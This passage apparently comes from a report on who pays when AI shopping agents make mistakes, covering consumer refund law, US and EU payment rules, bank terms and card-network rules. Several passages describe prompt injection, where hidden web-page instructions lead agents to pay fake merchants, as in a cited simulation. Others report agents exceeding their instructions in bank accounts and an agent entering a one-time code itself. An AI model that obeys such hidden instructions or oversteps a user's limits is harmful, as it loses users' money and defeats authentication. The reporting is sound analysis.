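The exception does not cover digital services, such as cloud storage, which let a consumer create, process, store or access data. In 2019 EU lawmakers explained that the supplier's continuing involvement justifies giving consumers time to try such a service, and that the rules for services should apply in cases of doubt. An agent that runs on the developer's servers throughout the subscription looks much more like cloud storage than a film.

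Under Google's *Apps, games, & in-app purchases (including subscriptions) refund policies in EEA countries*, buyers of digital content waive the right to withdraw, even when they subscribe to it inside an app, while buyers of digital services can cancel within 14 days for a full refund. Apple applies the digital-content exception to all "Content", which it defines to include apps and in-app services. If Apple relied on that wording to refuse a withdrawal from an agent subscription, the user would have a good argument that the subscription is a service and the exception does not apply.

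The law lets a seller keep a share of the price for the time before withdrawal if the consumer expressly asked for the service to start straight away and the seller gave the required information. A user who withdrew from the travel agent after ten days of a 30-day month would then get back €13.33 of the €20. OpenAI's partial refunds for EU and UK residents follow a similar approach.

#### Faulty digital products

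Directive 2019/770 covers contracts for digital content and digital services, and it applies long after the first 14 days. The product must match the contract and have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect of that type of product. A seller can depart from those expectations only if the consumer was specifically told about the departure and expressly and separately accepted it. A warning in the terms and conditions that the agent may make mistakes would not be enough.

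If the product is faulty, the consumer must normally let the seller fix it, free of charge and within a reasonable time. The consumer can ask for a price reduction or end the contract if the seller cannot or does not fix the fault, if the fault returns, or if it is serious enough to justify skipping the repair. The consumer cannot end a paid contract over a minor fault, but the seller must prove that the fault is minor. For a subscription, the consumer gets back what they paid for the time the product was faulty and for any time remaining.

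The burden of proof also helps the consumer. When a fault appears during a subscription, the seller generally has to prove that the service was as it should have been. A user could hardly inspect an AI agent's inner workings to prove otherwise.

Consumers can seek these remedies from the trader that contracted to supply the product. When the store handles billing, its Irish company is a strong candidate to be that trader, for the reasons given in the discussion of who counts as the seller. Google states that it refunds purchases in the European Economic Area and the UK that are faulty or do not match their description. If a seller has to pay because of someone else's fault, the directive lets it seek to recover the money further up the supply chain, so a store could pursue the developer.

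In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. If it isn't, the consumer can ask for repair or replacement and, if that fails, for a price reduction of up to the full price. Separate regulations give consumers a 14-day cancellation period, with a similar exception for digital content.

The UK Act also provides a remedy beyond a refund that could apply to the deleted photos. Under section 46, if digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage, the trader that supplied it must repair the damage or pay compensation. A British user could argue that the agent's software destroyed the photos and claim the cost of restoring them. The trader might answer that it sold a service rather than digital content, or that reasonable care would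 not have prevented the deletion. The user would have to make this damage claim to the trader rather than choose it from a list of refund reasons.

### The cases over children's purchases

US consumers have no general right to return digital purchases within 14 days. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made app stores repay customers for charges on products that other companies built.

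The cases concerned children who bought virtual items in games with a parent's account. In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. The FTC alleged that after a parent entered a password, a child could make more purchases for 15 minutes, and that Apple did not explain this to parents. Google settled similar allegations, about a 30-minute window, for at least $19 million that September.

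The FTC sued Amazon in July 2014, and Amazon fought the case. In April 2016 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had charged account holders for in-app purchases without their informed consent. Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017, which made more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds. Amazon's case is the strongest precedent of the three because Apple and Google settled before any court had ruled on the allegations.

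Outside developers made many of the games, but the stores ran the billing and normally kept 30% of each sale. The FTC treated charging people without their consent as the store's own unfair practice, so it did not have to show that the store was the seller or that the game was defective. The same reasoning could apply if an agent bought extra features through a store's billing after its user approved only a single purchase.

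The travel app's subscription is different because the user knowingly agreed to pay €20 a month. The user's complaint is that the agent worked badly, and the FTC cases did not decide whether a store must refund a product for that reason. The cases also did not concern money that customers spent outside the stores' billing systems, and the agent paid for the flight outside those systems.

### What happens to the €20

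Suppose the user subscribed through Apple and asked the agent for a Friday flight, but it booked one for Saturday. The user's quickest option is Apple's Report a Problem. Apple might refund the €20 subscription fee within days without any legal argument, or it might refuse.

If Apple refuses and the user is still in the first 14 days of the subscription, withdrawal is the simplest legal claim, because the user does not have to show that anything went wrong. The user would probably get a partial refund. If the mistake came in the fifth month, the user has to rely on Directive 2019/770 and argue that the agent was faulty.

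The user has a reasonable case, because a travel agent that cannot follow a clear instruction about the day lacks a quality most customers would expect. The seller's best answer is that customers know AI agents make occasional mistakes, so one wrong booking in five months does not make the whole service faulty. If a programming error confused dates throughout the month, the user should recover most or all of that month's fee. If the agent usually got dates right, the seller might refund only a few euros or offer a repair.

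Even a fully successful claim would not recover the other €1,800. Apple's Report a Problem page lists only purchases that Apple billed, and ending the subscription contract returns only money paid under it, so neither covers the flight or the payment to the fake merchant. The photos had no purchase price, so there is nothing to refund for them.

The user could still ask the seller of the subscription for damages, which Directive 2019/770 leaves to national law. In Germany, for example, a seller that breaks a contract generally has to compensate the customer unless it proves it was not at fault, so a German user might try to recover the €900 from the company that supplied the agent. But a court, not the store's refund department, would have to decide who that company was, whether the mistake broke the contract and whether the user should have noticed the wrong date.

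Taking the €20 can also make the larger claims harder to prove. Apple's *Check the status of a refund for apps or content* warns that customers may lose access to what they return. If the agent's history of instructions and bookings is inside the app, the user could lose that too. A user who plans to claim the €900 should save the history before asking for the refund.

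## When a purchase by an agent counts as authorised

The €900 and the €300 both went through the user's card, so the user would ask the bank that issued it for a refund. US, EU and UK law all require a bank to refund most or all of a payment that its customer did not authorise. If the customer did authorise it, these laws usually do not require a refund, however bad the purchase was.

Lawmakers designed these rules for stolen cards and leaked passwords, where the customer has usually never dealt with whoever spent the money. An agent's user, however, chose the agent, gave it a way to pay and told it to buy something. The dispute is over how far the agent's later actions count as the user's own decisions.

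### Theft, misexecution and deception

An agent can spend a user's money wrongly in three ways:

- *Theft.* A stranger gets into the user's account with the travel app and has the agent buy a €400 train pass.
- *Misexecution.* The user asks for a Friday flight and the agent buys a Saturday one for €900.
- *Deception.* A web page misleads the agent into paying €300 to a fake merchant.

Theft resembles the cases lawmakers had in mind, because the person who decided to buy had no permission from the user. Misexecution involves no criminal. Deception falls between them, since the agent had permission to spend but a criminal directed the spending.

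Deception also comes in two forms. A fake hotel site may look real enough to fool a person, but the agent was still trying to do what the user asked. Or the page may use prompt injection, where the agent follows instructions hidden in the page and may buy something the user never asked for. The user has a better claim in the second case.

### How often shopping agents go wrong

Agents have made few real purchases, so the best evidence on their mistakes comes from simulations. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published results from Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for restaurant meals and home improvement. Agents acting for 100 customers looked for suitable businesses among 300, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and each paid one business. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as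 much advantage as making a better offer.

The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. When a business hid instructions in its messages, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on two smaller open models sent all their payments to that business. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But the difference between models matters for the travel case, because an app's user rarely knows which model the developer rents.

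Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary shopping in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed agents a mock shopping page, randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and recorded what the agents bought. Newer models did better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but a product's position on the page still strongly affected whether an agent chose it.

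Much of this behaviour would not help a customer dispute a purchase. If someone asks for a good kettle and the agent buys a mediocre one from the top of the page, the purchase is poor, but the agent has stayed within its instructions. An agent that books a Saturday flight when told to book a Friday one has made a clearer mistake.

Reports from banks are more recent but vaguer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that by October 2026 banks had detected personal agents working inside customers' accounts. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some of these agents appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this.

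### Debit cards in the United States

US Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

Actual authority is permission that the user really gave. *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, divides it into two kinds. An instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday at up to $400 each gives express authority. An instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday also gives implied authority, which lets the agent use some discretion. If this were the only test, an American with the wrong flight would have a good case, because the agent had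 authority to buy a Friday ticket and bought a Saturday one. A ticket for a day when the user cannot travel is of little benefit, though the bank might reply that a valid ticket is still a benefit.

However, the definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that an access device is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to initiate transfers.

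The official commentary on the regulation applies the exclusion to relatives and co-workers who go beyond what the consumer allowed. If a father lends his son a debit card to buy $20 of groceries and the son spends $500 on trainers, the father is liable for the whole $500. If the same rule applied to agents, the user would have to pay for the Saturday flight.

The exclusion does not cover someone who got the access device through fraud or robbery. It also should not cover a thief who breaks into the user's agent account, because the user never gave the thief anything.

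When a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, describes the limits in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). A customer who reports within two days of discovering the problem is liable for at most $50, and one who reports within 60 days is liable for at most $500. After that, the customer's liability has no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

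### Whether software can be a "person" with access

The exclusion applies only when the consumer gave the access device to a "person". Regulation E, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and software is neither.

Some lawyers think this makes no difference. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, treats it as largely settled that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what the recipient does with them, whether the recipient is "human or AI". The bank can also argue this without calling software a person, because the developer is a company, which is a person under the regulation, and the agent is the developer's tool. On this view, a user who types a card number into the travel app has given the card to the developer.

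The opposite reading takes the definition literally, so the exclusion does not apply because the user gave access to a program, not a person. The Consumer Bankers Association does not endorse this reading, but its paper leaves open whether a consumer who authorises an agent has "provided" an access device at all. This is a concession, because the association's member banks would save money if the exclusion clearly applied.

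The literal reading can work against the user. A transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. Suppose someone runs an open-source agent on their own laptop, with no company operating it. If the agent is not a person, the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment with their own tool, much as if they had set up an automatic payment badly. On that argument, the payment would not count as unauthorised.

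The travel app's user is therefore better off conceding that a person, the developer, initiated the payment, and denying that the developer received an access device. The wallet makes that denial more plausible if it gives the agent a token that only the agent can use, because the token is then arguably not something "that can be used by the consumer" to make transfers. A bank would answer that the user connected the card to the wallet so that the agent could pay with it.

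Courts had not yet applied the law of agency to autonomous AI systems when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed the question in late 2025. In the travel case, the bank has the stronger argument because the user deliberately gave a company the means to spend. The token argument is reasonable but untested.

### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), use is unauthorised when the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit.

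Apparent authority exists when a person's own conduct leads others reasonably to believe that someone else may act for that person. If an employer sends an assistant to a stationery shop every week with the company card, the shop can rely on the assistant's authority even on a day when the employer has privately told the assistant to buy nothing. A user who registers a card with an AI agent and sends the agent to shop has arguably created the same impression. Goodwin concludes that apparent authority "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls the point unclear at best.

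The doubt again comes from treating software as a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. But the purchase would probably still count as authorised, because a court could find that the developer had apparent authority, or that the cardholder used the card with the program as an instrument.

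Credit card users can also dispute a charge, even one they authorised, if they or their "designee" did not accept the goods or services, or if the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The issuer must receive written notice of the dispute within 60 days after sending the first statement that shows the charge. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the account and the merchant normally bears the loss.

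Under this right, an American who paid the fake merchant by credit card should recover the money even if the payment was authorised, because nothing was delivered. Someone who paid by debit card might not, since Regulation E has no similar rule for debit card purchases.

It helps much less with the flight, because the airline delivered the ticket the agent ordered. The user could say they never accepted a Saturday ticket, but the airline would answer that the agent accepted it as the user's designee. Goodwin's briefing warns merchants that customers who simply regret a purchase may claim a failure of acceptance or delivery.

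The same briefing gives a harder example than a booking for the wrong day. An agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction, but the passenger has only one hour to clear customs and check in their bags again. The user never mentioned connection times, but anyone would want enough time to make the connection. The briefing predicts that disputes will concentrate on unstated conditions like this one, and that courts will have to decide them case by case.

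### Whether the contract with the airline holds

A customer who cannot reverse the payment might try to undo the purchase itself. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, governs contracts that computers make. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own statute on electronic signatures and records.

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The act defines an electronic agent as a program used to initiate an action or respond on its own, without an individual's review. An AI shopping agent fits that definition, so a seller such as an airline can hold the user to a contract the user never saw. The act's official comments describe such a program as a tool and say that the person who uses it is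 generally responsible for the results.

Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, a shopper might type 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. To cancel, the shopper must promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not use them. A seller cannot remove this right by contract.

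Section 10 is a poor fit for the travel user's case. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* notes in its summary of the act that the individual must have made the error, but here the user gave the right date and the agent made the mistake. An airline website would also usually show the date before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct it, even if the buyer is software that doesn't detect the error. The drafters in 1999 protected people who make mistakes on systems that give them no chance to correct them, but did not provide for errors made by the buyer's own software.

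### Consent under EU law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers both debit and credit cards. Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. PSD2 has no exclusion for people to whom the customer gave access, so whether an agent's purchase is authorised depends on what the user consented to, not on whether software is a person.

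On one reading, the payment was authorised because the user, directly or through the agent, approved paying €900 to an airline. Whether the ticket was for Friday or Saturday is a matter of the purchase and doesn't concern the bank. On the other reading, consent depends on the user's instruction. The user agreed to pay for a Friday flight, so a payment for any other flight was made without consent.

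The wording favours the first reading, because it ties consent to a form agreed between payer and bank. The bank agreed to accept a fingerprint or a token, and was not told about the user's instruction about Friday. The second reading is stronger where the user set a limit in a form the bank had agreed to recognise. If the bank let the user cap the agent's payments at €500 and the agent spent €900, the user could reasonably say that this payment fell outside their consent.

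#### What the bank has to prove

A bank that says its customer authorised a payment must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Under Article 72, a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. A valid token may show that the travel app made the payment, but not whether the user or a thief instructed the app to make it.

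How the payment was approved also matters. For most online payments, PSD2 requires strong customer authentication, a check of two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. A user who used a fingerprint to approve €900 to the airline can hardly deny consenting to the payment, even if they overlooked the date. If the payment was unauthorised and the bank did not require this check, the customer bears none of the loss unless they committed fraud.

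#### What the customer may have to bear

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects fraud by the customer and reports this to the authorities. If a thief used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or code, the customer may have to pay up to €50, unless they could not have detected the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment. UK law works the same way, with a limit of £35.

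Customers lose this protection if they were grossly negligent, for instance with their passwords. A bank could argue that typing an online banking password into an unknown agent is grossly negligent. That argument would be weaker if the agent worked through a licensed payment initiation service, because PSD2 lets customers use such services to make payments from their bank accounts. The travel user linked a card to a wallet and gave the agent no banking password, so gross negligence would be hard to show.

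#### A refund for an unexpected amount

PSD2 also offers a refund for some authorised payments. Article 76 applies to payments initiated by or through the payee, which can include card payments. The customer must show that the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and that the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. They have eight weeks to ask, and the bank then has ten business days to pay or give reasons for refusing.

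Hotels and car hire companies are the usual examples, because a customer may agree to pay the final bill before knowing the amount. An agent given a loose instruction could create the same situation. If a user asked an agent for "a flight to Lisbon", had never paid more than €250 for one, and was charged €900, Article 76 might help. The bank would reply that the authorisation did specify an exact amount, because the agent submitted one when it paid.

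The travel user does not get even that far. Their complaint is about the day, and Article 76 concerns only the amount.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

The EU is replacing most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025. The regulation has a transition period, so PSD2 still applied at the end of 2026.

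As Parliament described the deal, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters will count as unauthorised, and the payment company will be liable for the full amount. This is the change that matters most for agents. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent send €300 to a criminal, the user could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment by giving the command, while the bank would argue that the agent initiated it and the fraudster only supplied misleading information. The regulation also requires banks to reimburse some victims of criminals who impersonate their bank.

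The Commission's proposal would also have helped users of agents by extending the unconditional eight-week refund for direct debits to card payments that a merchant initiates under a standing mandate. Users would not have to explain what was wrong with the purchase. But when an agent buys a ticket at an airline's checkout, it normally initiates the payment on the buyer's behalf, so the refund right would probably not cover the €900.

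### How banks put agent losses on customers

In the autumn of 2026, before courts had settled what authorisation means, several US banks rewrote their terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do. Some blocked such agents altogether.

Wells Fargo's change is the best documented. Its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that, from 24 November 2026, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a stronger clause from the full terms, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The customer is liable even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection statute provides otherwise, according to *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026), which draws on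 reporting by Wired.

The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for people they appointed to use their accounts. It treated those people's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", as authorised. The bank has in effect extended this rule to software.

송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citibank's terms make a customer who gives an outside agent access responsible for everything it does, even if it carries out an instruction wrongly or someone hacks it to steal money. PNC restricted transfers and payments by unapproved agents, and Bank of America warned customers not to give their login details to AI systems.

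JPMorgan Chase keeps outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on 13 October 2026 that letting any outside agent in was too risky for clients and the bank. The news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*, relays a social media post saying Dimon also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift when customers give agents access to their accounts. The post is weak evidence that the bank has changed its liability policy, and Hong's account of the call does not mention a change. *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'* (김, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later said customers should never share a password with any person or thing. Banks were also considering read-only access, which would let an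 agent see a balance but not move money.

Banks have a reasonable complaint, because they did not choose the agent, cannot see its instructions and earn nothing from its subscription. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argued that AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents with customers' money, according to The Korea Daily. But the new terms assign the loss to the customer, who is left to pursue the developer.

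#### How far the terms can go

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes any waiver of the rights it grants ineffective, so a bank cannot use its terms to take them away. If the law treats a hacker's transfer as unauthorised, the customer is still protected even if the bank's terms call it authorised. Citibank's reported rule on hacked agents is therefore open to challenge, at least for consumer accounts. PSD2 similarly stops banks from agreeing terms that leave consumers worse off than the directive allows.

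The terms have more effect where the statute is ambiguous. A customer who agreed that an agent's orders count as their own will find it harder to argue that the agent lacked authority to buy the Saturday flight. The terms may also discourage people from claiming money that the bank owes them.

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 8 December 2026). The state may still conclude that the banks' terms are lawful. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that the federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. Financial services lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to lawsuits, according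 to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Payment companies may choose to offer some protection. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) names American Express as the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI.

### The €900 and the €300 under each law

The table gives the most likely result in each situation, assuming that the user reports the problem promptly and that the agent paid without the user approving the individual purchase.

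| Law | Theft through the agent | Wrong flight, €900 | Fake merchant, €300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E, US debit card | Unauthorised, refund above the cap | Probably authorised, no refund | Disputed, with the bank slightly ahead |
| Regulation Z, US credit card | Unauthorised, customer bears at most $50 | Probably authorised, weak claim of non-acceptance | Disputed, but refundable for non-delivery |
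| UETA, US contract law | Depends on who the law treats as the buyer | Contract probably binding | Fraud may make the contract voidable |
| PSD2, EU cards | Unauthorised, customer bears at most €50 unless grossly negligent | Probably authorised, no refund for the wrong day | Disputed, depends on the form of deception |

In the EU, the €300 payment is the hardest to classify as authorised or unauthorised. If the user asked for a hotel and the agent chose a convincing fake one, the payment resembles a scam in which a person is fooled into paying. Banks usually treat such payments as authorised under PSD2. If hidden text made the agent buy something the user had never asked for, the user has a much better argument that they didn't consent, because they neither approved the payment themselves nor gave an instruction that covered it.

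The criminal's later charges are easier to classify. If the agent gave the fake merchant the actual card number and the merchant later used it to charge another €500, the user did not consent to that second payment, which a single-use token would have prevented.

The bank has the better argument over the €900 under each of these laws. It received a valid order from software that the user had chosen and connected to the card, and it paid a real airline the right amount. The user's strongest evidence, the instruction to book Friday, shows that the agent failed but does little to show that the bank did. On this evidence, the user has a better claim against the developer than against the bank.

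## How card network rules decide who bears a disputed purchase

A bank that owes its customer no refund by law may still be able to get the money back through the card network. Visa and Mastercard let issuers reverse payments, including some that the customer authorised, for reasons the statutes do not cover. Someone who pays by debit card for a hotel room that does not exist may have no statutory right to a refund, but the network's rules normally allow a chargeback.

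These rules are contracts between companies. Visa says its rulebook governs the banks and other financial institutions in its system. Merchants' agreements with their acquirers bind them to the rules. Cardholders have no contract with Visa, so they have to take a complaint to the issuer, and the network's rules give them no right to make the issuer pursue it. The published rulebook omits proprietary information and some security details.

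### A chargeback from start to finish

Suppose the €300 that the agent paid to the fake merchant was for a hotel room. The chargeback would go roughly as follows:

1. The user tells the issuer that the hotel does not exist. For most complaints the issuer has about 120 days to file a dispute, counted from the payment or from the date when the merchant should have delivered.
2. The issuer looks for a matching category in the network's rules. The main ones are fraud, missing or faulty authorisation, processing errors such as charging twice, and consumer disputes, which include goods that never arrived or did not match their description.
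3. The issuer files the dispute and usually credits the user's account provisionally. The network moves €300 from the acquirer to the issuer.
4. The acquirer takes the €300 from the merchant, normally with a fee on top.
5. The merchant accepts the loss or contests it within a few weeks by sending evidence, such as a signed delivery receipt.
6. If the evidence convinces the issuer, it takes back the provisional credit. If not, the banks can escalate the dispute until the network decides it. The losing bank pays the network's fee, which can exceed the amount in dispute.

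A fake hotel has no evidence of delivery, so the user should keep the €300. If the fraudster has emptied the merchant account and vanished, the acquirer bears the loss. This gives acquirers a reason to check merchants before letting them accept card payments.

The €900 flight is hard to dispute at the second step because none of the usual categories covers a customer whose own software chose the wrong day. The airline exists, charged the right amount once, and issued a valid ticket for the flight the agent ordered. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a summer 2026 newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, found no code for agents' mistakes in either network's public dispute guides, and no category of evidence for how an agent had interpreted its instructions. According to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*, Visa was developing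 dispute rules for agents, partly because banks feared a flood of calls from customers who said their agent had misunderstood them.

### How an identity check moves fraud losses

In a fraud dispute, both the cardholder and the merchant can be innocent. For example, a thief might use a stolen card number to buy a flight on an airline's website. The cardholder bought nothing, and the airline provided the flight in good faith. For online sales, the merchant bears this loss by default.

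The merchant can shift the loss to the issuer by having the issuer check the buyer first. The usual tool is 3-D Secure, a protocol that sends details of the purchase and the buyer's device from the checkout to the issuer. The issuer's system then scores the risk, using up to 150 pieces of data, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. These include browser settings and the buyer's location and behavior on the page. If the risk looks low, the buyer notices nothing. Otherwise the issuer asks for a one-time code or a fingerprint.

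The merchant attaches proof of this check to its payment request. If the cardholder later says that a stranger made the purchase, the issuer generally bears the loss because it authenticated the buyer. This liability shift covers only fraud, so an airline that never issued the ticket would still face a chargeback for non-delivery.

Tokens can have the same effect. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) states that the merchant pays for a disputed agent purchase unless it wins the dispute or an authenticated token payment shifts fraud liability to the issuer. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* agrees about fraud but gives no clear answer on who is liable when a shopper says the agent misunderstood. Both companies sell services to merchants, but their accounts are consistent with how card networks treat other online payments.

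Issuers could therefore bear much of the losses from fraud that agents make possible. Mastercard cites a survey in which 78% of financial institutions expected agentic commerce to increase fraud significantly.

### Why an agent's purchase fits neither type of payment

Card networks distinguish payments by who starts them. In a *cardholder-initiated* payment, the customer approves the particular purchase when it is made, for example when buying a ticket on a website. In a *merchant-initiated* payment, the merchant charges a stored card with permission the customer gave earlier, as a gym does every month. Each later charge includes a reference to the first payment, when the issuer checked the customer's identity.

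FBT Gibbons argues that an agent's purchase fits neither type. Suppose the user tells the travel agent on Monday to buy a flight to Lisbon when the fare falls to €900, and the agent buys one on Thursday night while the user is asleep. The user took no part in Thursday's payment, and the airline did not start it. Because the agent chose the airline, there may also be no earlier payment to refer to.

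Treating the purchase as cardholder-initiated can make it fail. An agent that runs on a server connects from a data centre, never touches a screen and produces no typing rhythm. This looks like an attack to the issuer, so it asks for a code or a fingerprint. The agent cannot supply a fingerprint and normally does not receive the code, so the payment times out.

This failure is less certain for an agent that works inside the user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, because the issuer sees a familiar device and the user may be there to approve. An agent that could read the user's text messages might enter the code itself. The payment would then go through, but the check would no longer show that a human had approved it.

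Merchants have two workarounds, neither designed for consumers' agents. They can run 3-D Secure without the customer present if they can link the payment to an earlier permission that the issuer authenticated. They may also be able to use an exemption meant for companies' purchasing systems. FBT Gibbons reports that issuers' approval rates vary considerably because some apply their checks more strictly than others.

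The card networks are now moving the identity check earlier, to when the user instructs the agent. In the European purchases that Visa announced in July, cardholders authenticated with passkeys, which let people approve something using the fingerprint or face check on their own device. A passkey can show that the user gave an instruction, but not that the agent followed it.

### Visa's rules for agents

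Before Visa wrote rules for agents, JPMorgan's head of merchant services told Payments Dive that it was unclear who had to fix an agent's mistake, and that the rules were "not fully formed yet". Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for agents to 18 April 2026. In the October 2026 edition of Visa's Core Rules, the provisions are in section 4.1.23. Accounts by lawyers and vendors describe these main requirements:

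- The agent provider must register with Visa and must verify and authenticate the user's instruction, according to Goodwin.
- The user must define payment instructions for the agent and acknowledge responsibility for what it does, according to TinyFish.
- The agent must pay with a token rather than the card number, and someone must verify identity in the way Visa specifies, according to FBT Gibbons.
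- Order confirmations must stay on file for 120 days, which matches the usual period for filing a dispute.

Visa also uses its registry of agents to check an agent's digital signature when the agent asks for payment credentials.

The most important provision for users is rule 4.1.23.10, which, according to Chargeflow, makes the cardholder responsible. TinyFish, writing before the October edition, quotes Visa as saying that the cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

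Under this wording, users are treated as if they had typed in the card number themselves. They can no longer argue that the agent made the purchase and they did not, but they keep the arguments that any shopper has. A user whose agent books a hotel that does not exist can still claim non-delivery. The travel app's user gets no chargeback for the wrong day, because someone who personally clicked on the wrong day would not get one either.

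The rule cannot take away statutory rights because it is a term in a private rulebook. It affects the user indirectly, through the acknowledgement the agent provider collects and the issuer's decision whether to file a dispute.

Rule 4.1.23.10 also has to fit with Visa's zero-liability policy, under which cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised purchases. That is more generous than the statutory caps. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Visa has confirmed the policy covers payments by AI agents. The most natural reading is that zero liability protects a user whose agent has been taken over by a thief, while rule 4.1.23.10 applies when the user's own agent makes a bad choice. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the user's own registered agent makes the payment but a criminal gives the command.

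#### What Visa can check before the payment

Visa compares the agent's request for payment credentials with the instructions the user authenticated, and then compares the merchant's payment request with the agent's request. If the user set a limit of €500, these checks should stop a €900 ticket. They are much less likely to stop a ticket for the wrong day, because a payment request normally shows the merchant and the amount but not the travel date. Visa could catch that mistake only if the instructions and the booking both included the date in a form its systems could compare.

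Visa (2026) also published a benchmark on 5 November in which 22 AI models from 12 labs attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV for a customer who had not stated every requirement. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models would buy the wrong thing. A model had to learn enough about the customer to justify its choice, so even a lucky guess counted as a failure. The tasks were also vaguer than an instruction to book a flight for Friday. But the gap between the best and worst models matters more to users now that rule 4.1.23.10 makes them responsible for the agent's choices.

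### What Mastercard and American Express protect

By April 2026, Mastercard had not added provisions for AI agents to its public Transaction Processing Rules, according to FBT Gibbons. It handles these agents through its Agent Pay programme, which lets merchants recognise agents that Mastercard has approved and block others without changing their websites' code. An approved agent then enters a token in the ordinary card fields at checkout.

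Agent Pay protects merchants from unknown agents and keeps the card number hidden. The vendor Eco writes that ordinary token rules determine who bears fraud losses. Eco says the issuer pays if the token was valid and the payment stayed within the user's limits, and that consumers keep their usual chargeback rights. That is plausible, but FBT Gibbons describes the treatment of agents under Mastercard's rules as an inference from provisions Mastercard wrote for other payments.

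Neither the token nor the usual chargeback rights would help with the wrong flight. Mastercard warns in its material on agentic payments that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent".

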